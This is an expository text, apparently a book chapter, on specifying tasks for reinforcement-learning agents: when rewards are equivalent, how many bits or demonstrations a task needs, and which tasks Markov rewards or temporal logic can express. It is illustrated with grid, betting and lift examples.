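When a move's outcome is random, the designer can change the reward in one more way. Suppose a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The designer can add 3 to the reward for succeeding and subtract 27 from the reward for staying put. The average change is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = 0, so no policy's expected total changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this *S′-redistribution* because it moves reward between the possible next states.

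It has been proved that two rewards rank every policy in the same order in a given environment exactly when you can turn one into the other using only positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

Preserving only the optimal policies leaves much more freedom. Skalse and Abate prove that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is a function ψ on the states such that

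E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. The function ψ plays the part of the best total that the agent can get from each state. No action does better than ψ(s) and the optimal ones reach it, so ψ really is the best total under the new reward. The theorem also works as a recipe: pick any ψ, set the reward of each optimal action so that it exactly reaches ψ(s), and give every other action anything lower.

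A specification equivalence set requires even less, since only one policy has to remain optimal.

| What has to stay the same | Condition on the new reward |
|---|---|
| One policy is optimal | For some ψ, no action exceeds ψ(s), and that policy's actions reach it |
| The complete set of optimal policies | For some ψ, no action exceeds ψ(s), and exactly the old optimal actions reach it |
| The order of all policies | Positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution only |

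Which standard the designer needs depends on the optimizer. For a robot that starts in the corner, penalties of 100 and 0.01 for the forbidden cell make the same routes optimal but rank the other routes differently. With a penalty of 100, a ten-move route that avoids the cell scores −10, which is better than the −108 for an eight-move route through it. With a penalty of 0.01, the eight-move route scores −8.01 and becomes the better of the two. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest preserving the whole order if the algorithm may not find the best policy.

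The numerical difference between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they are equivalent. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart numerically but rank all policies alike. A reward scaled down close to zero is numerically close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

### One environment or many

So far, the designer has known which environment the agent will be in. If one specification has to work in several environments, two tasks are interchangeable only if they are interchangeable in every one of them. Adding an environment can therefore split a group of interchangeable tasks, but it can never merge two groups.

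For example, suppose the robot on the grid must also be able to travel from the bottom right corner to the top left. The forbidden cell is the same for both trips and is never a corner. Each message must now specify one route for each trip. Two messages are no longer enough. Any route for one trip crosses any route for the other at some cell that is not a corner, so the first message's route for the original trip crosses the second message's route for the new trip at such a cell. If that cell is forbidden, both messages fail.

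Three messages are enough:

- If the forbidden cell is on the top edge or inside the grid, both trips go along the bottom and then up the side.
- If it is on the bottom edge next to a corner, both trips start with one move up and one move inward, then continue up and along the top.
- If it is anywhere else on the bottom or sides, both trips start with one move inward along the bottom, then go up and along the top.

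A change in the transition probabilities can cause worse behaviour than an extra trip. When the designer added 3 for a successful move to the right and subtracted 27 for staying put, this changed nothing on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the move always succeeds, each move to the right is worth −1 + 3 = 2 and each move back is worth −1, so the robot can again collect reward forever by going back and forth.

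Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that moves to a new environment when its reward is known only up to S′-redistribution in the old one. They show that the expected reward could be anything for any state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments. If the probabilities differ for every state and action, any policy could be optimal in the new environment. Positive scaling and potential shaping are safe because they preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

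This result holds only when the reward can vary with the next state. If the designer writes the reward as R(s, a), there is nothing to redistribute across next states, so the reward is safer to reuse in another building.

The groups can shrink further. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a person gives an agent a series of tasks. The person's preferences, θ, assign a number to each state and stay the same across tasks. Each task has its own environment and reward R, and the agent should maximize R + θ. Two versions of θ call for the same behavior in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

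The proof uses a task in which the agent chooses one of two states and stays there. Suppose the difference between θ and θ′ is larger in one state than in the other. We can choose R so that the two states are equally good under R + θ. They are then not equally good under R + θ′, so the optimal policies differ.

Even multiplying θ by a positive number can change the behaviour called for here, because θ is weighed against R. If the person's preferences subtract 100 for entering a wet room and a delivery there earns 150, the agent should go in. If the designer doubles all the numbers in θ, the penalty becomes 200 and the agent should stay out. In a single task with a known reward, the designer might only need to mention the wet room.

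### What the optimizer needs to know about the world

How much of the environment the designer needs to describe depends on which payoffs are possible. In the bet, the payoffs are fixed, so the description doesn't need to distinguish a p of 0.92 from a p of 0.95, because action 1 is best in both cases. If the safe reward might be 9.3, the difference matters, because the threshold would then be 0.93, which lies between the two values. If the payoffs could be anything, every difference in p matters.

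*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, August 2026) studies this question for Markov decision processes. It treats two sets of transition probabilities as equivalent if they give the same optimal actions for every reward of a certain form, so which sets are equivalent depends on that form.

Rewards that depend only on the state separate the fewest models. Batra gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. The table shows the chance that each action leads to state 1.

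| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in state 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Action b in state 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Action a in state 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Action b in state 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The numbers in the two models are quite different, but in both, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1. So b is always best if state 1 has the higher reward, and a is always best if state 0 does. A designer who knows that the reward will depend only on the state can therefore replace the whole table with the sentence "b leads to state 1 more often than a does."

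If rewards can also depend on the action, that sentence is no longer enough. Suppose each step in state 1 pays 1, the discount factor is 0.8 and taking b in state 0 carries a penalty of 0.15. Taking b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4 under model P, which is enough to outweigh the penalty, but by only 0.1 under model Q, which is too little.

For rewards of this form, r(s, a), Batra proves that P and Q are equivalent exactly when

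Q(s, a) = [P(s, a) + (1/γ) e_s (L − I)] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each add up to 1. Here P(s, a) is the row of probabilities for the next state, e_s is a row with a 1 in position s and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The same L has to work for every state and action. It converts the values of states under P into their values under Q, and it leaves the gap between any two actions exactly as it was. So equivalent models agree on which action is best and also on how much better it is.

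This leaves less freedom as the number of actions grows. With n states and m actions in each, a model has mn(n − 1) free numbers. If all its probabilities are above zero, the equivalent models near it form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions, a fraction 1/m of the total. Rewards that also depend on the next state fix the transition probabilities completely in every state where the agent has at least two actions.

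A designer usually has a limited range of rewards in mind, so could leave out more than these results allow. How much more is an open question, because Batra's theorems assume one knows the optimal actions for every reward of the given form. Batra also warns that a model can be good enough for choosing actions and still predict incorrectly what will happen next. For example, an optimizer that receives only the sentence about a and b can choose correctly between them, but it cannot predict how often the agent will end up in state 1.

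## Counting the information a task needs

Once a designer knows the equivalence sets for a domain, they can calculate how much information a specification needs. The specification has to lead the optimizer to a policy that is optimal for the true task. Suppose a set of k policies includes an optimal one for every task in the domain. The designer and the optimizer can number these policies in advance, so the designer only has to send a number from 1 to k. If all messages have the same length, this takes log₂ k bits, and the minimum is log₂ of the smallest such k. With fewer messages, the optimizer could not return enough different policies to cover every task.

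Dennis's example of a car with failed brakes is the extreme case. Steering into the first wall is best at any speed, so k is 1 and the driver needs log₂ 1 = 0 bits about the speed.

On the grid, no single route works for all 23 tasks, but two routes that meet only at their ends cover all of them between them. So k is 2, and the designer needs 1 bit. Naming the forbidden cell takes log₂ 23 = 4.52 bits, so about 3.5 bits of the cell's position make no difference to the robot.

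In the bet, each of the three actions is the only best one for some values of p, so k is 3 and the count is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Specifying one bet in binary takes two digits, which leaves one of the four combinations unused. Specifying several bets together can take fewer digits per bet. Five bets have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of best actions, which fit into eight digits, or 1.6 per bet.

The value of p is a real number, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits. Rounding to two decimal places shortens the message to log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits, which is still four times as long as necessary. Rounding can also lead to the wrong action. If p is 0.896, the rounded value is 0.90, where action 1 and the safe action tie. An optimizer that breaks the tie by picking action 1 gets an expected utility of 8.96 instead of the safe action's 9.

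### Common policies and rare ones

Fixed-length messages use as many bits for a rare policy as for a common one. If the designer and the optimizer both have the expected frequency of each policy, they can use shorter messages for the common ones, as the dispatcher did with the parcels. The average length then falls to roughly the entropy of the best policy.

If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the safe action is best 80% of the time and each guess 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.92 bits. A simple code uses 0 for the safe action and 10 and 11 for the guesses, averaging 1.2 digits per bet. Coding the bets in pairs reduces the average to 0.96, and longer batches can bring it as close to 0.92 as the designer likes.

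*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* proves that the entropy is the minimum when every situation has a single best action. A rule that never loses anything must output the best action every time, so its output carries the full information about which action is best.

Ties can lower the count further. On the grid, either route works when the forbidden cell is one of the nine inner cells. If all 23 cells are equally likely and the designer always sends the same message for those nine, the two messages have probabilities of 16/23 and 7/23, and the entropy is 0.89 bits. If the designer splits the nine cells between the messages, the entropy is nearly 1 bit.

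If the robot has many grids to cross, the designer can send fewer than 0.89 bits per grid. Suppose there are 100 grids. Before seeing any of them, the designer and the optimizer agree on a long list of plans, each with one randomly drawn route per grid. The designer then sends the number of the first plan that avoids all 100 forbidden cells. If the random routes spread evenly over the cells at each distance from the start, this takes about 54 bits, or 0.54 per grid, and no code does better on average. But the list would need about 2⁵⁴ plans, which makes the method impractical.

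### What the count depends on

Each of these numbers depends on the situations in which the task must be done, as well as on the task itself. If the forbidden cell is never on the right-then-up route, the designer of the grid needs 0 bits. If the robot also has to travel from the bottom right corner to the top left, the designer must choose among three messages instead of two, so the count rises to 1.58 bits.

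In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) prove a general version of this for learned representations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from an image before its final layer produces an answer. For any family of tasks, there is a coarsest representation good enough for all of them. Adding tasks either leaves it unchanged or makes it finer. A representation good enough for one task may therefore lack information the next one needs. In one experiment, nine pairs of representations differed by an average of only 0.0036 in their scores on the original task. When the researchers reused them for new tasks with few examples, one kind scored 0.17 higher than the other.

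The average length of a message can still fall when the domain grows. Suppose p is always below 0.1 or above 0.9, with equal chances. The designer needs only two messages of 1 bit each. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the number of messages rises to three, but the average falls to 0.92 bits, because most tasks in the larger domain call for the same action. These averages also depend on the designer having the right frequencies. A designer who uses the code 0, 10 and 11 when p is always extreme uses two digits for every bet, although one would be enough.

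The count also leaves out whatever information the optimizer already has. The 1-bit message for the grid works only if the optimizer has stored the two routes. There are 70 shortest routes, so describing one takes log₂ 70 = 6.1 bits, and describing two takes about 12.3. For a single trip, it takes fewer bits to name the forbidden cell, at 4.5 bits, and let the optimizer plan the route. From the fourth trip onward, storing the routes takes fewer bits in total, because the initial 12.3 bits plus 1 bit per trip add up to less than 4.5 bits per trip.

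The ability to plan is also a kind of prior knowledge. An optimizer that can find a route around any forbidden cell does the same job as a table with 23 entries, without anyone having to fill in the table.

### What an optimal policy reveals about the environment

The optimizer on the grid has full information about where its moves lead, while an optimizer at the other extreme has no information about what its actions do. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study this second case from the opposite direction in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asking how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing a policy that is optimal in it.

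Their setting has n states and m actions, and every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The policy is deterministic and picks its action from the current state alone. They prove that the best such policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. Mutual information is symmetric, so an optimizer needs the same amount of information about the environment to return that policy.

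The proof counts equivalence sets. There are mⁿ deterministic policies, since each of the n states has m possible actions. The proof then needs two facts:

- Ties almost never happen. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities (a "real analytic" one), and a function of this kind that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume.
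- Every policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Take an environment where policy π is optimal and any other policy π′. In each state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. In the new environment, π′ does exactly what π did in the old one, so π′ is now optimal. The swap doesn't change volumes, so the two policies' sets are equally large.

Each set therefore fills 1/mⁿ of the space, and learning which set contains the environment gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

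With 25 states and four actions, the count is 25 × 2 = 50 bits. That is far less than it takes to describe the environment, which has 4 × 25 × 24 = 2,400 free probabilities, each a real number. But 50 bits is also exactly what it takes to write down one action for each of the 25 states, so when the optimizer has this little information, the designer can do no better than dictate the whole policy. The grid needs only 1 bit because the optimizer already has a model of where the moves lead and the robot has only one trip to get right.

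The result holds for discounted rewards, average rewards over time and a fixed number of steps. Environments need not be equally likely, as long as their probabilities are symmetric across actions. The swap fails if rewards also depend on the action. If action b carries an extra penalty, for example, it is best in fewer environments than action a, so the policy is easier to guess and carries fewer bits. The same happens in a real building, where most moves lead to the next cell. Harwood and colleagues also leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

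### Accepting a small loss

For a single decision, there is a way to calculate how many bits the designer saves by accepting slightly worse behavior. It comes from *rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed to find the fewest bits that keep the errors in a message below a given level. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* measures the error as *regret*, the utility lost by taking some other action instead of the best one. For a true task w and an action a, the fewest bits that keep the average regret at or below ε are

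R(ε) = min I(w; a), over all rules for choosing a given w whose average regret is at most ε.

In the bet, an optimizer that gets no message should always take the safe action. Another action is better only when p is above 0.9 or below 0.1. At p = 0.92, for example, action 1 is worth 9.2 and the safe action 9. With p uniform, the average loss from always playing safe is 0.1, so the designer can gain at most 0.1 on average by sending the full 0.92 bits.

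Some rules fall between these extremes: the designer recommends a guess only when p is far enough from the middle. The table shows the average loss for some of these rules, the bits each one uses, and the fewest bits any rule needs for the same loss.

| When the agent guesses | Average loss | Bits used | Fewest bits possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| p above 0.9 or below 0.1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| p above 0.93 or below 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
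| p above 0.95 or below 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Never | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The first savings in bits sacrifice little of the possible gain. The second rule saves more than a fifth of the bits and loses 9% of the gain, because the guesses it leaves out are hardly better than the safe action.

The numbers in the last column come from rules that involve chance. The best rule has the form

p(a | w) ∝ p(a) × exp(−β × regret of a in task w),

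where p(a) is how often the rule uses action a overall, and β sets how heavily regret counts. A large β gives nearly perfect behavior. As β falls, the action depends less and less on the task. In the bet, such a rule makes action 1 gradually more likely as p rises past 0.9, instead of switching to it at a fixed point. The formula needs p(a), which itself depends on the rule, so a computer starts with a guess for p(a), works out the rule, updates p(a) and repeats until the numbers settle. This procedure is known as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

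How much information the designer can leave out depends on how much loss each mistake causes. If the best action is better than every other by at least γ, an average loss of ε allows a mistake in at most a fraction ε/γ of such cases. On the grid, taking a blocked route causes a loss of 100, so a designer who will accept an average loss of 1 can let the robot take one on at most one trip in a hundred.

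A low average loss can also include large losses on some tasks. The rule that never guesses loses 0.1 on average but 1 when p is 0 or 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 on every task, a designer still needs all three messages. The fractions of a bit yield savings only over many messages, since a single message that carries any information takes at least one digit.

The calculation assumes that the message affects just one decision. If the optimizer keeps the message, information that changes nothing now may become useful later. For example, a robot that knows exactly where the floor is wet can use that information tomorrow, when it starts from a different corner.

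### Counting in demonstrations

Many people would rather show a robot what to do than write a message, so it also makes sense to count demonstrations. *Machine teaching* is the study of how to choose the smallest set of examples that will teach a given learner a given thing. In 2018, Brown and Niekum applied it to inverse reinforcement learning.

The reward weights that make a policy optimal satisfy a list of inequalities, and each demonstration establishes some of them. The teacher wants the fewest demonstrations that together establish all of them. This is a set cover problem, like finding the fewest routes that serve every task on the grid. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

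1. Compute the optimal policy for the true reward.
2. Write down the inequalities for which that policy is optimal.
3. Remove every inequality that follows from the others.
4. Generate a run of the policy from each starting state and note which inequalities it establishes.
5. Pick the run that establishes the most, then the run that adds the most to it, and so on until none are missing.

In the six-cell grid with one grey cell, SCOT would stop after one demonstration, the long way around from the top right.

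Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. They compared it with Cakmak and Lopes's earlier, volume-based algorithm. The table gives averages, with the older algorithm at its most accurate setting.

| | Pairs shown | Loss in utility | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
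| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 seconds |

The older algorithm used half as many demonstrations because it stopped before it had taught the task. SCOT's count may be somewhat above the minimum, since it picks demonstrations greedily. Brown and Niekum give it a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For greedy covering, this figure normally means that a given number of greedy picks covers at least 63% as much as the best possible picks of the same number. It doesn't mean that the complete list is within a fixed percentage of the shortest one.

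A few demonstrations can still take many bits to write down. Naming one of 81 cells and one of four actions takes 8.3 bits, so listing 17.16 such pairs takes about 143 bits. Listing an action for every cell takes 162 bits.

A learner can get more out of a demonstration if it is designed to assume that the demonstration was chosen for teaching. Brown and Niekum built a learner that looks for rewards under which a demonstration is both optimal and informative. In one example, a single run fits several policies. A standard learner treats them as equally likely, but theirs favors the policy that a good teacher would have used that run to show. People seem to teach this way. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from 2016 in which participants behaved differently when teaching a task than when just doing it. Even standard algorithms learned better from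 the teaching demonstrations.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of demonstrations too. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in an 8-by-8 grid that slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. The observer already knows that the agent has to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. The detour would be odd if these were the only rules, so the observer can guess another, that the agent has to dry off before recharging if it gets wet.

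Their algorithm represents each candidate task as a small machine that reads the tile colors along a run and accepts or rejects the run. It looks for a task that keeps the sum of two lengths small. The first is the number of bits needed to write down the machine. The second is the demonstration's *surprise*, the negative logarithm of its probability if the agent were pursuing that task, which is roughly the length of a code for the demonstration. In tests, one or two demonstrations were enough to identify a task.

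*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to several environments and to other kinds of feedback, in which a person compares two runs, corrects a run or stops it partway. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit, and it establishes one inequality. A demonstration establishes many, because it shows that a run is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. In tests with five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most.

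With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed down the task the most, because they can rank any two runs, including bad ones and ones that start in different places. Much of that ranking is unnecessary for the agent if the designer has only one environment, but it may determine which route is best in another.

Larian and colleagues also prove that no amount of feedback from one environment is enough if a second environment involves trade-offs that never come up in the first. For example, feedback from a building without stairs cannot show how far a robot should go to avoid them. Their algorithm therefore chooses the environments first and the feedback second, each time taking whatever adds the most inequalities. They tested it on 50 small grid worlds, ten of which they held back. Demonstrations from an average of 4.3 worlds were enough for zero loss in those ten. The same number of demonstrations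 chosen at random came from an average of 5.2 worlds and still left a loss.

### The shortest message names the answer

The two sentences of the 1-bit language for the grid mean "go right, then up" and "go up, then right." To choose between them, the designer has to know which route is clear, but the optimizer was supposed to find that route. In any language that reaches the minimum, messages stand for policies, so a designer who can pick the right message has already solved the task, and the optimizer only has to look up the policy.

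Extra bits let the designer avoid this work. Suppose the grid has 20 rows and 20 columns, and any of the 398 cells other than the start and finish may be wet. A floor plan takes 398 bits, one for each of those cells. A shortest route has 38 moves, 19 in each direction, and there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ such routes, so naming one takes 35 bits. The floor plan is eleven times as long, but the designer can draw it by walking around the building, and it is better to let a computer search the billions of routes for a clear one.

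The difficulty arises only when different tasks share a policy. Suppose the whole floor is dry and the robot has to stop at one of 24 destinations. Each destination needs its own policy, so naming the destination takes as many bits as naming the policy, log₂ 24 = 4.58. The designer can then give the shortest possible specification by naming the destination, and leave all of the planning to the optimizer. To use fewer bits than it takes to name the task, the designer has to merge tasks that share an optimal policy, which requires knowing what is optimal in each.

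The language's designer can do that work once for everybody. In the bet, the designer can calculate the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, and later users only need to compare their own p with them. This works well when the domain is small, the test is easy and the payoffs stay the same. If the safe reward changes, so do the thresholds, and users who follow the old rule may choose the wrong action. The 20-by-20 grid has no such simple test, because whether a route is clear depends on every cell along it.

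Minimal demonstrations have the same problem, since SCOT starts by computing the optimal policy. Brown and Niekum point out that a learner that doesn't know the policy can't use SCOT to decide what to ask, so they used it as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. In 100 random grids of 100 cells, each learner repeatedly picked a state and received an optimal run from there. Asking about states where the learner was most uncertain which action to take was no better in the long run than asking at random, but asking where its current best guess risked the largest loss came close to SCOT.

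A learner can therefore learn from close to the fewest possible demonstrations even if the teacher doesn't work out which ones those are. But the teacher still has to know the best route from every state the learner asks about. A designer who knows the floor but not the route can only answer questions about the floor, and some of those answers will concern cells that the robot would never have entered.

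## Choosing what the language can express

A designer can find the shortest sentence that specifies a task only if the language can express that task. The designer can check this in advance by listing the tasks in the domain and looking for a sentence that specifies each one. Markov reward functions are the obvious language to check first, because most planning and learning algorithms accept them.

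Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can always express a task that consists of one deterministic policy depending only on the current state, because the designer can subtract a point whenever the agent departs from that policy. A Markov reward may not be able to express a task that specifies more than this, for example that several policies are acceptable or that some mistakes are worse than others.

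### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy outside the set is unacceptable.
- An ordering of policies. The designer might rank some as great, some as good and some as terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
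- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The designer might want the agent to reach a goal safely within 30 steps, or at least a halfway point within 20.

Orderings are useful because they can rank failures, which naming a goal does not do. In a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

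A reward function expresses an ordering of policies if ranking them by expected total reward from the start state gives that ordering. Abel and colleagues use two standards for whether a reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies. The strict standard requires all the acceptable policies to tie for the highest total. The loose standard allows their totals to differ, as long as each is higher than the total of every unacceptable policy.

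### Two lifts

Each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and colleagues' counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state, as in "exclusive or".

Suppose a robot takes a lift once in the morning and once in the afternoon. There are two lifts, A and B, and the building's manager wants the robot to use each of them once a day to spread the wear. The state is just the time of day. The policies AB and BA are acceptable, and AA and BB are not. Write m for the morning rewards and n for the afternoon rewards, after any discount:

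| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Yes | m_A + n_B |
| BA | Yes | m_B + n_A |
| AA | No | m_A + n_A |
| BB | No | m_B + n_B |

The totals of AB and BA have the same sum as the totals of AA and BB. If AB and BA both scored higher than AA and BB, their sum would have to be larger, so no reward expresses the task by either standard. The same sums rule out the corresponding orderings of policies and trajectories.

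If the manager objects only to BB, the loose standard can be met. A reward of 1 for each ride in lift A gives AA a total of 2, AB and BA 1 each, and BB 0. The strict standard still cannot be met, because any rewards that make the first three policies tie also make BB tie with them.

The robot's choice of lift does not affect which state comes next, but Abel and colleagues prove that the task is inexpressible with any transition probabilities and any discount factor. A policy that is optimal from the start takes only optimal actions in the states it reaches. If AB and BA both reach both states, then both actions are optimal in both states, so AA and BB are optimal too. If one of the acceptable policies never reaches the second state, its action there does not affect its total reward, so it ties with an unacceptable policy.

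A manager who is happy with either AB or BA loses nothing, because the designer can write a reward for AB alone with zero specification error. The missing sentence matters when the choice has to stay open. If lift A is sometimes out of order in the morning, the robot should take whichever lift is running and use the other in the afternoon, which no rule based only on the time of day can achieve. The designer has to add the morning's lift to the state. A Markov reward that gives −1 for taking the same lift twice then works.

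### The exact condition for a set of policies

Skalse and Abate give a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of policies to be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward. It must be possible to list one or more permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from these lists, including policies that choose at random.

If a set has such lists, the designer can assign a reward of 0 to permitted actions and −1 to all others. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given reward earn the same maximum total from each state. The permitted actions are those that can achieve this total, and any combination of them is optimal.

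The task "always go in the same direction" fails the condition. On a grid it has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. To allow all four, the list would have to include every direction for every cell, which would also permit a policy that goes right in one cell and up in the next. The condition also rules out tasks that require randomness, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

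The condition applies to policies that are optimal from every state. For the robot that always starts in the corner, the lists matter only in the cells it reaches.

The condition also lets us count the sets that pass. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 15 non-empty sets of them. Each state has three possible lists, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 sets pass. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, and 7⁴ = 2,401 sets pass out of about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Small sets pass much more often. A pair of policies passes if they differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 of the 3,240 pairs, or one in ten. These figures treat all sets as equally likely, but the sets people want are probably more regular.

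### Building the reward, or finding that there is none

Abel and colleagues also present an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected total is a sum over state-action pairs, in which each reward is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. For the strict standard, the steps are:

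1. List the neighbors of the acceptable policies. A neighbor is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. For every acceptable policy and every neighbor, compute the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same total, and every neighbor to have a total at least ε lower.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that there are none.

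Checking the neighbors is enough because one can make any policy optimal by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering the total. If an unacceptable policy were the best, a series of such changes would lead to it from an acceptable policy and would pass through a neighbor at least as good as the acceptable policies, which step 3 rules out. As in the one-step test for reward weights, each policy on the 25-cell grid has at most 75 neighbors to check.

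For the lifts, the neighbors of AB and BA are AA and BB. Since the two pairs have the same sum, the largest possible ε is zero, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of its input, but the input includes a list of all the acceptable policies, which can be enormous. The speed also depends on allowing any real number as a reward. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding rewards that produce a given ordering is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

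The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their requirements. Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward but no single reward works in all of them. For example, suppose the agent should take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one building, this policy keeps the agent in the first room, so the designer can reward being there. In another building, the actions have the opposite effects, and the policy keeps the agent in the second room. No reward that depends only on the room works in both buildings, but one that also depends on the action does, since the designer can subtract a point for every wrong action.

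Abel and colleagues tested how often a reward can express a random task. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets had a suitable reward under the loose standard than under the strict one. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other, as one would expect from the lists of permitted actions.

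A second experiment used a textbook grid of four by three cells with a goal and a fire, where a move goes sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire moves at right angles to the direction it needs to go until a slip carries it forward. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies when trained with the reward built for this set. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behavior. The comparison slightly favors the first reward, because whoever built it already knew the right policies.

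### Tasks that need a whole ranking

Skalse and Abate mostly require a reward to rank all policies as the designer does, because an optimizer may not find the best one. Markov rewards fail this stricter test on almost all tasks of three common types.

The first type combines several objectives. Suppose a designer scores a robot separately on speed and safety and wants to rank policies by the lower of the two scores. One policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 and 10. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected 5 on both, so the designer ranks the coin toss above either policy. But under any single reward, the coin toss gets the average of the two policies' totals, which cannot exceed both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a combination of objectives only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes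 "safety first, and speed only to break ties" and "as fast as possible, provided safety is at least 8".

The second type involves risk aversion. A designer may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If the agent makes only this one choice, the designer could lower the prize. Over many steps, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward ignores. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable runs alike and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one reward's totals are a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. The designer therefore cannot make large totals count for less, unless each state of the environment records everything that has happened so far.

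Tasks of the third type, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*, depend on what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start." In a known building, the designer can find every room whose door locks behind the robot and penalize entering it. The designer has to do this again for each new building, because no single reward expresses the instruction everywhere. Such instructions are attractive when a robot trains in an imperfect simulation, because a robot that avoids places from which it could quickly get into danger has some margin for error if the simulation is slightly wrong.

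### Sentences about whole runs

A sentence in *linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes a complete run. It joins statements about single steps with "and", "or" and "not", and can also use the time operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, the robot's task on the grid is "always outside the wet cell, and eventually in the far corner". As in the earlier logical languages, a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the sentence. The lift task can be written simply as "lift A and next lift B, or lift B and next lift A".

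The language in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, which comes with a tool called SPECTRL, is a restricted form of temporal logic with an added operator for doing things in sequence. One of its sentences could tell a quadcopter to fly to a place q, take a photograph there and return to its owner at p:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

- "reach q" is true in a state if the quadcopter is within a small box around q.
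- "achieve" makes this a goal. The run succeeds if the statement is true at some step.
- The semicolon means "and then". It must be possible to cut the run into two parts so that the first reaches q and the second reaches p.
- "avoid O" is true in a state if the quadcopter is outside the region O, such as a building. The sign ∧ means "and", so the statement in the last bracket is true only while the quadcopter is outside O and has fuel left.
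- "ensuring" requires that statement to be true at every step.

The only other operator for tasks is "or".

Where a quadcopter halfway between p and q should go next depends on whether it has already been to q. The tool therefore adds a *task monitor*, a small state machine that records which parts of the task are complete. For this sentence, the monitor has four states and four registers. The registers store how close the quadcopter came to q and to p, its smallest distance from O, and its lowest fuel level. The reward for a completed run is the smallest of these four numbers. An incomplete run gets partial credit for each stage it finishes and for getting close to the next one, so the learner has feedback to learn from before its first success.

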